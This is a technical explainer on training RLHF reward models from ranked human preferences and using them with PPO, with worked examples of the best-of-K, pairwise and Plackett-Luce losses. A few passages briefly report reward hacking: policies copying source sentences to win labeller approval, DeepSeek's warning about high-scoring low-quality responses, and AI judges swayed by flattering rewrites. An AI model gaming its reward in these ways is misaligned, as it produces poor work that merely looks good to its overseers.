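# Training Reward Models on Ranked Responses with Cross-Entropy, and Using Them in PPO

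## What a reward model is and where it sits in training

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the score. Developers train it on human judgments about which responses are better, then use its scores to train another network, the language model that writes the responses. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts to make highly rewarded behaviour more frequent. In most of its classic uses, such as games, the reward is part of the task, but written responses have no built-in reward, so the reward model supplies one.

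### How a language model assigns probabilities to responses

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a complete response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. A three-token response with token probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. Because a response of several hundred tokens has a tiny probability, the calculations use logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The log probability of the three-token response is ln 0.5 + ln 0.8 + ln 0.9 = −1.02.

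A language model is a probability distribution over all the responses that could follow a prompt. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes it this way and calls it a policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that picks actions. Training the policy moves probability from some responses to others, so the training program needs a signal that indicates which responses to make more likely and which to make less likely.

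### Why the score has to be learned

Ordinary language-model training makes the next token of existing text more probable, which does not necessarily make the model's answers good. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) explains that this objective does not distinguish an invented fact from a slightly wrong choice of synonym, and that it pushes the model to imitate the poor examples in its data along with the good ones. A developer could instead try to write a formula for quality. Summarisation researchers did this for years with ROUGE, which measures the word overlap between a summary and a human-written one, but several groups found that it correlated poorly with human judgment.

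*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike et al., 2017) gives the example of training a robot to scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear how to write that function, though any cook can see whether the egg came out right. The paper's method is for goals like this, which people can recognise but may be unable to specify or even demonstrate.

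Ziegler and colleagues compared a ready-made reward with a learned one on the task of continuing a passage of fiction in a positive tone. One policy maximised the output of a sentiment classifier trained on Amazon reviews, and the other maximised a reward model fitted to 5,000 human choices. Human judges preferred the second policy's continuations 77% of the time. The judges came from the same labelling company that supplied the training choices, a practice the team itself calls perilous, so the figure mostly shows that the learned reward captured what those labellers liked.

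Training uses too many responses for people to score every one in practice. In the same experiments, the policy went through two million prompt-response pairs during training, 400 for each human choice. A reward model learns from a small number of human judgments to predict how people would judge the many responses no one has read, and its predictions can be wrong.

### The mathematical terms

Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to all three scores would not change them. A language model's final layer also uses softmax to produce its token probabilities.

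The logistic function, σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ), turns any number d into a value between 0 and 1. For example, σ(1) = 1 / (1 + 0.37) = 0.73. Applying it to the gap between two scores gives the same result as softmax. With scores of 2 and 1, the gap is 1, and softmax gives the better response 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that human choices follow this rule, so the probability of preferring one response to another is the logistic function of the gap between the responses' scores. Christiano and colleagues compare the model to Elo points in chess, where the difference between two players' points is used to estimate who will win.

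Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts the choices people made. It is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to those choices. If a person picks the response to which softmax gave 0.665, the loss is −ln 0.665 = 0.41, but it rises to −ln 0.090 = 2.41 if they pick the response at 0.090.

A gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each adjustable number in the network. Each slope gives the change in the loss per unit of change in that number, and training moves every number a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The slope with respect to the score gap can be calculated the same way. The loss is −ln σ(1) = 0.3133 at a gap of 1 and 0.3106 at a gap of 1.01, so the slope is (0.3106 − 0.3133) / 0.01, or about −0.27. Because the slope is negative, widening the gap lowers the loss.

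Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is the average, under the first distribution, of the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second, and it is zero when the distributions are identical. Suppose a policy has only two possible responses, and their probabilities have changed from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.8 and 0.2. The divergence of the new policy from the original is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193.

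### The three stages

The standard training sequence comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3, which continued text, into InstructGPT, a set of models that followed instructions.

| Stage | Prompts in InstructGPT | What people supply | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | about 13,000 | written example answers | the starting policy |
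| Reward-model training | 33,000 | rankings of 4 to 9 responses | the reward model |
| Reinforcement learning with PPO | 31,000 | nothing new | the final policy |

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same next-token objective as pretraining, but on a small set of prompts paired with good answers. Afterwards, the model responds to a question instead of adding more questions, as it might have before. Developers keep a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model, called the reference model.

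To make the reward model, Ouyang and colleagues took the fine-tuned language model and replaced the final layer, which produces token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number. Starting from a language model matters because scoring a response requires understanding it. Labellers ranked several responses to each prompt, and training used a cross-entropy loss on the score gap in every pair to raise the preferred response's score relative to the other's. The reward model had 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) even when the policy had 175 billion. The smaller size saved a lot of computation, and the team had found that training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable. Because the loss depends only on differences between scores, they then shifted the scores so that the labellers' own example answers averaged zero.

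In the reinforcement learning stage, the policy writes a response to a prompt from the dataset and the reward model scores it. The program subtracts a KL penalty from the score, which grows as the policy departs from the reference model. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits the benefit of any single large change to the policy, then adjusts the policy's token probabilities. PPO also needs a value network, or critic, which estimates the reward to expect from a partly written response. The advantage is how much better the result was than that estimate. A full PPO set-up uses four networks: the policy, reference model, reward model and critic.

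All this is a narrow form of reinforcement learning. As Nathan Lambert explains in the RLHF Book, a response in the standard set-up does not determine the next prompt, and the reward normally arrives once, for the whole response. A game-playing program, by contrast, makes a long series of moves, each of which changes the position it faces next.

Labellers preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues caution that the procedure fitted the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, made up mostly of about 40 contractors and the researchers who instructed them. A separate set of labellers, who had produced no training data, preferred the InstructGPT models at about the same rate as those who had.

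### Where the method came from

Christiano and colleagues developed the approach on Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long and picked the better one, which took them three to five seconds on average. The team trained the reward model on these choices with a cross-entropy loss while training the policy to maximize the model's current scores. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which no reward function existed. The team trained the policies with A2C for the games and TRPO for the robots, and did not yet use PPO.

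Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues applied the idea to a pretrained language model, GPT-2. Labellers chose the best of four responses, and the reward model's loss used a softmax over the four scores. The researchers then trained the policies using PPO with a KL penalty. The policies did well on the style tasks, but on summaries they learned to copy whole sentences from the source, possibly because labellers treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

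Stiennon and colleagues kept the summarisation task and worked much more closely with their labellers. Using about 65,000 comparisons, they trained a 1.3-billion-parameter policy whose summaries people preferred to human-written ones 61% of the time. Summaries from a model ten times larger that had only supervised training were preferred 43% of the time. Some of the advantage came from longer summaries, and correcting for length reduced the preference for the feedback-trained models by about 5%. InstructGPT then extended the method from one task to whatever prompts customers wrote. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT, it said it had used "the same methods as InstructGPT", with small differences in data collection.

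### Where reward models and PPO are in use now

Developers now make two choices separately that InstructGPT bundled together: where the reward comes from, and which algorithm turns it into updates.

On tasks where a program can check the result, that check has largely replaced the reward model. This approach, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, covers exact answers in mathematics, code that has to pass tests, and output that has to fit a format. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes it as the field's general direction since RLHF. The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek used rule-based rewards for the reasoning experiments and avoided a neural reward model. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes DeepSeek's statement that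 such a model "may suffer from reward hacking" in large-scale training, which means that the policy finds low-quality responses that score high. NVIDIA trained its Nemotron 3 Super model with 21 automatic verifiers.

Many requests have no such check, and learned preference models are still used for these. The RLHF Book notes that even DeepSeek-R1's final training stage mixed verifiable rewards with reward models for general preferences. NVIDIA's developer guide *Mastering Agentic Techniques* recommends RLHF where rules cannot capture what people prefer. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) describes current practice as many rounds in which a reward model, or a language model acting as judge, scores fresh responses. The optimiser in each round may be PPO, rejection sampling (further fine-tuning on only the best-scoring responses) or DPO, which learns directly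 from preference pairs and needs no separate reward model.

According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek has since dropped single-number reward models altogether in its V4 series, even for tasks that are hard to verify. The policy network itself judges responses against written rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its writing. The process still uses a small amount of human annotation. This is one company's account of its own models, but hard-to-verify tasks are where conventional reward models had seemed least likely to be replaced.

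PPO has lost ground mainly to Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in earlier work on mathematics. GRPO samples several responses to one prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline, so it needs no critic. The critic is typically as large as the policy, and *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* estimates that removing it saves roughly half of training memory and computation. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, report that open-source developers have largely abandoned critics since DeepSeek-R1. The review *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) still calls PPO the principal algorithm for RLHF. Both can be true, because much of the move to GRPO took place in training on tasks whose results can be checked. It is hard to tell which method the leading commercial models use, because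 their developers do not publish full training recipes.

Researchers are also becoming interested in critics again. Wei and colleagues compared the two ways of estimating advantages in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, under the same policy objective. PPO's critic generally helped when each update used few responses. On mathematics problems, at about 1,000 responses per update, GRPO overtook the PPO variant that relied most on its critic and drew level with the variants that relied on it less. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, report that a method with a carefully designed critic, sampling one response per prompt, matched or beat a group-based method on mathematical reasoning. The language-model tasks in both studies had checkable or reference-based rewards, so the results are relevant to the choice of algorithm but don't show how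 well critics work with a reward model learned from human rankings.

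## Collecting rankings and ratings from people

Before collecting labels, a team building a reward model has to decide how many responses each labeller will see, which models will write them, and how the labeller will judge them. These decisions limit what the reward model can learn, because training can't recover judgments that the team didn't collect.

### How many responses to show

A labeller has to read and understand the prompt before judging responses to it, and for summarisation the prompt may be a whole article. Ziegler and colleagues showed labellers four responses at a time so that they could judge more responses for each prompt they read. Ouyang and colleagues showed four to nine responses and asked for a full ranking, which let them collect comparisons faster.

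Ranking K responses gives K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so four responses give 6 and nine give 36. A labeller who only picks the best of four provides only three, because the choice shows that the labeller prefers that response to the other three, but not how those three compare with each other.

The 36 pairs from a ranking of nine responses contain less information than 36 separate judgments, because some pairs follow from others. If a labeller puts A above B and B above C, then A must be above C. Nine responses have 362,880 possible orders, so a ranking carries at most as much information as 18.5 yes-or-no answers. The pairs also share a prompt and a labeller. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them into one dataset as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted (learned the particular examples instead of the general pattern) in a single pass. They got better results by keeping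 all the pairs from a prompt together.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, point out another drawback of ranking many responses at once, which is that a rater's order can depend on which other responses are in the set. If raters instead compare responses in separate pairs, the number of comparisons needed grows quickly with the number of responses, and the answers can contradict each other, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

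### Which models write the responses

The reward model will have to score the policy's responses, so the usual advice is to label responses from the policy or a closely related model. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls such data on-policy. He uses the term more loosely than reinforcement learning researchers do, to mean that the responses come from the current family of models, though not necessarily from the exact version in training. Models write differently, so a reward model trained on one model's responses may score another's inaccurately. Lambert acknowledges that the need for on-policy data is poorly documented, but he cites the RewardBench 2 study in support, along with developers' reports that repeated rounds of RLHF helped.

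Most of the responses ranked for InstructGPT came from its supervised models, and some came from versions already trained with PPO. Ziegler and colleagues began with responses from the reference model and, in some experiments, kept collecting labels as the policy changed.

Responses from a single model are often hard to tell apart. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) instead drew on 30 open-weight models from 12 families. For each prompt, a group of small networks predicted every response's score and the uncertainty of that prediction. The paper's two new selection methods favoured pairs with a large predicted gap in quality. The resulting datasets matched or beat those from earlier methods with as little as one-sixth of the labelled data. A simpler method needs no labels. It pairs a response from a 0.6-billion-parameter model with one from a 32-billion-parameter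 model of the same family and treats the larger model's response as better. In the team's experiments, this worked well only for DPO.

A large language model supplied the labels in these experiments, so the saving may differ with human labellers. The main comparisons used DPO and a reward-model benchmark, so they do not test the situation Lambert's advice addresses, in which a reward model has to score one policy's writing throughout PPO.

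### Picking, comparing, ranking or rating

Ratings show how good each response is as well as which is better, but Ziegler and colleagues tried ratings from 1 to 10 and gave them up. Two good labellers would often put responses in much the same order but use different parts of the scale. Scores could bunch at 7 and 8, which would let a careless labeller pass the quality checks with a simple strategy. Scores also drifted during training, because labellers adjusted to the policy's changing output. On synthetic tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as numerical scores.

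Comparisons avoid the problem that people use rating scales differently. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that pairwise comparisons remain common because they are simple and fit naturally into probabilistic choice models such as Bradley-Terry. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts judged the same paintings both by comparing pairs and by rating them. They agreed with one another more when comparing pairs, on all four overall measures. One of these, Kendall's W, measures how closely several people's orderings match, and it was higher for comparisons in 14 of 15 groups of judgments. The advantage was largest for overall quality and tended to be larger for vaguer criteria. The study tested paintings rather than text, but helpfulness is also a vague criterion, so the result may apply to judging answers too.

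Some formats record how strongly a labeller prefers one response. Lambert describes a five-point scale, from "A is much better" to "B is much better" with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work. But Anthropic, like others, reduced these answers to a binary choice before training the reward model.

InstructGPT's labellers first rated the overall quality of each response separately, from 1 to 7, and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. They then ranked all the responses to the prompt. The reward model learned only from the rankings.

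The instructions given to labellers matter as much as the format. Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A labeller following these instructions could rank the same two responses one way for training and the opposite way for evaluation.

### What a ranking discards

Suppose a labeller rates four responses to each of two prompts.

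| Response | Rating, first prompt | Rating, second prompt | Rank for both prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Both prompts produce the order A, B, C, D and the same six pairs, but their ratings differ. The gap between the best and worst ratings is 3 points for the first prompt and 6 for the second, and the rating spread (the variance of the four ratings) is 1.25 for the first and 5 for the second. A loss computed from the order alone treats the two prompts identically.

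Converting ratings to a ranking also loses their overall level, so ratings of 7, 6, 5 and 4 give the same ranking as 4, 3, 2 and 1. As Lambert notes, the preferred response may be wrong, just less wrong than the others.

People don't answer consistently enough for ratings to be treated as a ranking plus distances. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected ratings and pairwise choices separately for the same responses, then checked whether the higher-rated response was also the chosen one. The two formats disagreed in 58% of 500 human comparisons and 59.4% of 42,000 comparisons by GPT-3.5-Turbo. The test was strict, since giving two responses equal ratings and then preferring one counted as a disagreement. With three possible answers (first, second or equal), random answers would disagree about 67% of the time, so the human result is not far from chance. Disagreements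 were more common when the responses were close in quality. People also seemed to weigh different things in the two formats, sometimes rating a denser response higher but choosing the more accurate one when comparing the two.

Bansal and colleagues then trained a reward model on each kind of AI feedback and used it to pick the best of several responses. When people compared the results, the ranking-trained version led the original model by 11.2 points and the rating-trained version led it by 5.3. When people rated the results instead, the leads were 4 and 5 points. Each evaluation format favoured the version trained on that format, so the experiment doesn't establish which kind of data is better.

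Some researchers convert ratings into pairs. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) derives preferences from the helpfulness ratings in one of its datasets, where three to five people rated each response independently.

### Ties

Ouyang and colleagues encouraged labellers to give two responses the same rank when their quality seemed similar, then dropped the tied pairs before training. If two responses tie in a ranking of four, five of the six pairs remain. Without the option of a tie, labellers would have had to guess, and their guesses would have been indistinguishable from firm preferences in the data. However, dropping ties leaves the reward model with no evidence that two responses deserve about the same score.

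An even-numbered scale, such as Anthropic's eight-point one, has no midpoint, so raters must choose one response over the other. The public comparison site Arena offers a tie button. Bansal and colleagues asked their AI rater about each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if its preferred response changed.

### How often people agree

Ziegler and colleagues measured agreement on which of four responses was best, using about 100 queries for each of two tasks.

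| Who made the two choices | Sentiment | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two authors | 62% | 61% |
| Two hired labellers | 38% | 46% |
| One author and one labeller | 44% | 38% |
| Random choice | 25% | 25% |

These figures come from the paper's appendix, but the main text gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between authors and labellers. Either way, the hired labellers agreed with others much less than the authors agreed among themselves. Even the authors, who knew what they were looking for, picked different responses about 40% of the time.

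InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, who had not gone through the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. These rates are for pairs of responses, so they can't be compared directly with the four-way rates. Two people choosing at random between two responses would agree 50% of the time. Agreeing on the best of four is also harder, since both people have to place the same response above three others.

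A made-up example shows how much agreement can depend on whether labellers pick the best of four responses or compare them in pairs. Suppose two labellers choose independently, and each picks A, B, C and D with probabilities in the ratio 8 to 4 to 2 to 1. They pick the same best response 38% of the time. If they compare the same responses in pairs, using the same ratios, they agree 64% of the time on average. With ratios of 64 to 16 to 4 to 1, the figures are 60% and 80%. On these assumptions, the 60% agreement among Ziegler and colleagues is stronger than the 72.6% among InstructGPT's labellers, because it corresponds to about 80% on pairs. Real rates also depend on how similar the responses are and how the researchers count ties. For example, Bansal and colleagues reported 62.7% agreement between people on pairs, but they compared one person with the majority of three others and gave half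 credit when only one side called a tie.

Disagreement can have several causes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some labellers have no real opinion and answer only because they have to. Others interpret the question differently, so that "helpful" means informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another. Repeating a question can expose labellers who have no real opinion, but not those who consistently apply an unintended meaning. In two feedback datasets, removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, and are more worried about value-laden questions.

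High agreement between labellers doesn't prove that their labels are good. If they use copied sentences as a quick sign of accuracy, as Ziegler's labellers may have done, they can agree and still reward the wrong thing.

Combining the answers also involves judgment. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites evidence that majority voting can under-represent some social groups. A 2026 paper by Ali and colleagues found that the rating scale and the treatment of disagreement can change how the trained model behaves.

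### Collection in 2025 and 2026

Developers now often buy human preference data from specialist vendors. Lambert describes a smaller contract as costing about $500,000 and running for six weeks, with weekly deliveries and much of the early data discarded while both sides work out the instructions. Because of the expense, many new teams use AI raters instead. Nobody outside the leading companies knows what mix of human and AI labels those companies use.

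Several recent projects try to get more from each human judgment. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) asks two to six people per prompt for a preference, yes-or-no labels for leaked or missing information, and written reasons. Ziegler and colleagues suggested something similar in 2019, expecting people to agree more easily on whether a response has a given problem than on which response is best. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) uses human-verified labels to guide AI annotation on a much larger scale. *Users as Annotators* (2025) collects preferences from ordinary users, who may know more than hired labellers about the subjects they raise but may also click carelessly. It shows them responses from a stronger and a weaker model and estimates each user's attentiveness from how often they prefer the stronger model's response.

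For AI raters, the case for comparisons is weaker. Tripathi and colleagues took responses that an AI judge had rejected and rewrote them to sound more assertive, wordy or flattering. The judge changed its preference in about 35% of cases when it compared pairs, but in only 9% when it scored each response separately. When responses followed their instructions equally well, four judges declared ties in 2% to 7% of comparisons, but gave identical scores 85% to 93% of the time when scoring separately. Identical scores were correct in that test, so it can't show whether separate scoring also misses small, real differences.

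*TaP* (2025) nevertheless has its AI raters compare pairs, a more expensive method meant to give more precise labels. But *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) found that preferences derived from separate AI scores matched human labels more often than direct AI comparisons did on summarisation, helpfulness and harmlessness data. One likely reason is that a single AI judge applies the same scale to every response, whereas Ziegler's labellers each had their own.

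## Turning a ranking into a cross-entropy loss

To train a reward model on rankings, developers turn each ranking into a loss to minimize. They assume a formula for how likely people are to make each possible choice, given the reward model's scores. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that this formula gives to the choice people actually made. Work on human preferences uses three main losses of this kind. The best-of-K loss uses only the top choice among K responses, the all-pairs loss splits the ranking into two-way comparisons, and the Plackett-Luce loss uses the full order.

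Suppose a reward model scores four responses to one prompt: A 2.0, B 1.0, C 0.5 and D −0.5. A labeller ranks them B, A, C, D from best to worst. The reward model therefore orders A and B incorrectly and the other five pairs correctly.

All three losses assume the same model of how people choose. As Lambert explains, the Bradley-Terry model gives every item a hidden positive strength, and an item's chance of winning a comparison is its share of the two items' combined strength. A network's score r can be negative, so developers set the strength to exp(r), which is e raised to the power r. In the example, the strengths are 7.39 for A, 2.72 for B, 1.65 for C and 0.61 for D, for a total of 12.36.

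### Best of K: one choice among all the responses

Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers only for the best of four responses, so their loss treats each label as a single choice among four. Softmax gives each response its share of the total strength, which is 0.598 for A, 0.220 for B, 0.133 for C and 0.049 for D. Cross-entropy compares these probabilities with a target of 1 for the chosen response and 0 for the others. The zeros remove every term except the one for B:

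loss = −ln [exp(r_B) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B) + exp(r_C) + exp(r_D))] = −ln 0.220 = 1.51

Ziegler and colleagues' paper calls this quantity a loss but prints the formula without the minus sign. A program that minimised the formula as printed would push the chosen response's probability towards zero. *Nemotron-Cascade*, a 2025 report on training reasoning models, also prints a log-probability with no minus sign, but describes maximising it, which is equivalent to minimising its negative. Anyone copying either formula into code needs to check whether the optimiser minimises or maximises.

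The best-of-K loss assumes only that labellers pick the top response with the softmax probabilities. It doesn't use the order of the rest, so it would still be 1.51 if the labeller had ranked the responses B, D, C, A. That wastes information when a full ranking is available. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) compared learning from full rankings with learning from the best choice alone on a driving task and a lunar-landing task, with 25 queries each. Full rankings led to the true reward function faster, and ranking three options worked as well as choosing the best of five.

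### All pairs: a separate comparison for every two responses

Ouyang and colleagues broke each ranking of K responses into its K(K−1)/2 pairs. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability that the preferred response wins, computed from its score minus the other's.

| Labeller's preference | Score gap | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | −1.0 | 0.269 | 1.313 |
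| B over C | 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.474 |
| B over D | 1.5 | 0.818 | 0.201 |
| A over C | 1.5 | 0.818 | 0.201 |
| A over D | 2.5 | 0.924 | 0.079 |
| C over D | 1.0 | 0.731 | 0.313 |

The six losses add up to 2.58, and their mean is 0.430. The pair that the reward model ranks in the wrong order accounts for about half of the total. The correctly ranked pairs still add to the total because the model assigns the correct order a probability below 1.

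The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes adding up the losses for all the pairs. Ouyang and colleagues also divided by the number of pairs, which gives each prompt the same weight. With a plain sum, a prompt with nine responses would contribute six times as many terms as a prompt with four. The formula in their paper includes both this division and an expectation over pairs. Taken literally, it would average twice, so the expectation presumably stands for a sum over each prompt's pairs.

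This loss assumes that the Bradley-Terry model holds for each pair. It also treats the pairs as if the labeller had made six unrelated decisions.

### Plackett-Luce: a series of choices

The Plackett-Luce model assumes that a labeller picks the best response, then the best of the remaining ones, and so on until none are left. Each pick follows a softmax over the responses still available.

| Step | Responses available | Pick | Probability | Loss |
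|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | B | 2.72 / 12.36 = 0.220 | 1.515 |
| 2 | A, C, D | A | 7.39 / 9.64 = 0.766 | 0.266 |
| 3 | C, D | C | 1.65 / 2.26 = 0.731 | 0.313 |
| 4 | D | D | 1 | 0 |

The probability of the ranking is the product of the four picks, 0.123, and the loss is −ln 0.123 = 2.09. For K responses in ranked order, with scores r₁ to r_K, the general form is:

loss = −Σₖ ln [exp(rₖ) / (exp(rₖ) + exp(rₖ₊₁) + … + exp(r_K))]

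The first step is the best-of-four loss, and the later steps add what the labeller revealed about A, C and D.

*Steered Not Stirred* (Sargood, Gallup and colleagues, 2026) gives an equivalent description. Adding an independent random error to each score and sorting the results from highest to lowest produces rankings with exactly the Plackett-Luce probabilities, provided the errors come from a bell-like distribution called the standard Gumbel. On this view, a labeller sees each response's quality with some error and ranks the responses by what they see. The errors also give the scores a unit. Their standard deviation is about 1.28, so a gap of 1 between two scores is smaller than the typical error on either one, and the lower-scored response often ranks higher.

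Picking from the top down is an assumption, since some labellers might find the worst response first and work upwards. If they used the same strengths in reverse, the probability of B, A, C, D would be 0.088 instead of 0.123. Neither the best-of-K loss nor the all-pairs loss depends on how the labeller arrived at the lower part of the ranking.

With only two responses, the three losses are the same. Softmax over two scores is the logistic function of their difference, there is only one pair to average over, and the Plackett-Luce series ends after one real choice. If the labeller had seen only A and B and preferred B, each loss would be −ln 0.269 = 1.31. Descriptions of reward-model training therefore often give the two-response formula and call it the Bradley-Terry loss.

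### Comparing the three totals

The losses of 1.51, 0.430 and 2.09 come from the same scores and ranking but measure different events. Comparing them with each other is therefore less useful than comparing each one with the loss of a reward model that gives every response the same score.

| Loss | What the model has to predict | Loss in the example | Loss with equal scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of four | one response out of 4 | 1.51 | ln 4 = 1.39 |
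| All pairs, mean | one response out of 2, averaged over six pairs | 0.430 | ln 2 = 0.693 |
| Plackett-Luce | one order out of 24 | 2.09 | ln 24 = 3.18 |

The example's reward model does worse than equal scores would on the best-of-four loss, because its only mistake is about the top response, but it does clearly better on the other two losses. Equal scores give a Plackett-Luce loss of 3.18 with four responses and 12.8 with nine, so Plackett-Luce losses are only comparable if the rankings have the same length.

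The losses also differ in which mistakes they penalise most. Suppose the labeller's ranking had been A, B, D, C, so that the reward model had the top two responses in the right order and the bottom two in the wrong order, again by a gap of 1. The best-of-four loss would fall from 1.51 to 0.51. The all-pairs loss would stay at 0.430, since it depends only on the six gaps, not on where they occur in the ranking. The Plackett-Luce loss would rise to 2.43. In the original ranking, B was chosen over three other responses, so a low probability was partly to be expected. In the new one, D is chosen over C alone, which the model gave only a 27% chance.

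### Why the pairs are not the probability of one ranking

The all-pairs loss treats each comparison as separate, so it isn't the negative logarithm of the ranking's probability. Multiplying the six probabilities in the table of pairs gives 0.076, while the ranking's probability under Plackett-Luce is 0.123. With these scores, the products for all 24 possible orders add up to 0.63, whereas the probabilities of all possible rankings must add up to 1. The missing 0.37 is the probability that six separate comparisons would contradict each other, for example by putting B over A, A over C and C over B, a cycle that no ranking can contain.

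The mismatch comes from using each response in K−1 pairs, which is three pairs in a ranking of four and eight in a ranking of nine. The loss treats every pair as a new decision, even when other pairs already imply its result. Ouyang and colleagues attribute the overfitting they saw when they shuffled the pairs to this repetition, since each response could enter up to K−1 separate updates.

Training on all pairs still works because, if rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model, the probability that B ranks anywhere above A is exactly the Bradley-Terry probability for those two responses. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, describe InstructGPT's method as replacing the probability of the whole ranking with a product of these pairwise probabilities. They prove that both the pairwise and whole-ranking methods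 converge to the true reward function as the number of rankings grows. With a large amount of data, the whole-ranking estimates vary less between samples, so that method needs fewer rankings to reach the same accuracy.

That advantage depends on strong assumptions. The proof requires people's rankings to follow the Plackett-Luce model and the score to be a weighted sum of fixed features, which amounts to training only the network's last layer. InstructGPT trained the whole network. For limited data, the error bounds that Zhu and colleagues derive look worse for Plackett-Luce because they contain an extra factor that grows with K. The researchers attribute this to a loose proof. They also expect K to stay small, and they cite advice to have people compare no more than seven options, though InstructGPT used up to nine.

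### Why a constant makes no difference

Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt multiplies every strength by the same factor. This factor cancels in every softmax, so the three losses don't change.

The constant can differ from prompt to prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) defines two reward functions as equivalent if the difference between them depends only on the prompt, and shows that equivalent functions predict the same preferences under both the Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce models. A reward model could score every answer to one prompt around 50 and every answer to another around −3 without affecting the loss. So if an answer to one prompt scores 4 and an answer to a different prompt scores 2, the labels don't support calling the first answer better.

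Developers therefore choose the level themselves after training, as Ouyang and colleagues did when they shifted InstructGPT's scores. Ziegler and colleagues set the average score of the reference model's responses to 0. They also scaled the variance to 1 to keep the scores consistent from one retraining to the next. Scaling, unlike shifting, changes the predicted preferences. Doubling the four scores in the example would raise the best-of-four loss from 1.51 to 2.18, because the model would be more confident and still wrong about B.

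Longer rankings don't remove the ambiguity, because the constant cancels at each step of the Plackett-Luce formula, just as it does for a pair. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) is therefore wrong to claim that pairwise models learn only differences in reward while models trained on whole rankings learn its absolute scale. A single ranking also doesn't show how much better the first response is than the third, although the guide says rankings do. Responses to two prompts can have the same order but very different ratings. A reward model can estimate these gaps from how often people prefer one kind of response to another, whether the data are rankings or pairs.

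### Preferences that go in a circle

Because each response gets a single score, if A scores above B and B above C, then A must score above C, whatever the training data. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds of A over C are the odds of A over B multiplied by the odds of B over C. In the example, the model's odds are 2.72 to 1 for A over B and 1.65 to 1 for B over C, so they are 4.48 to 1 for A over C, a probability of 0.818.

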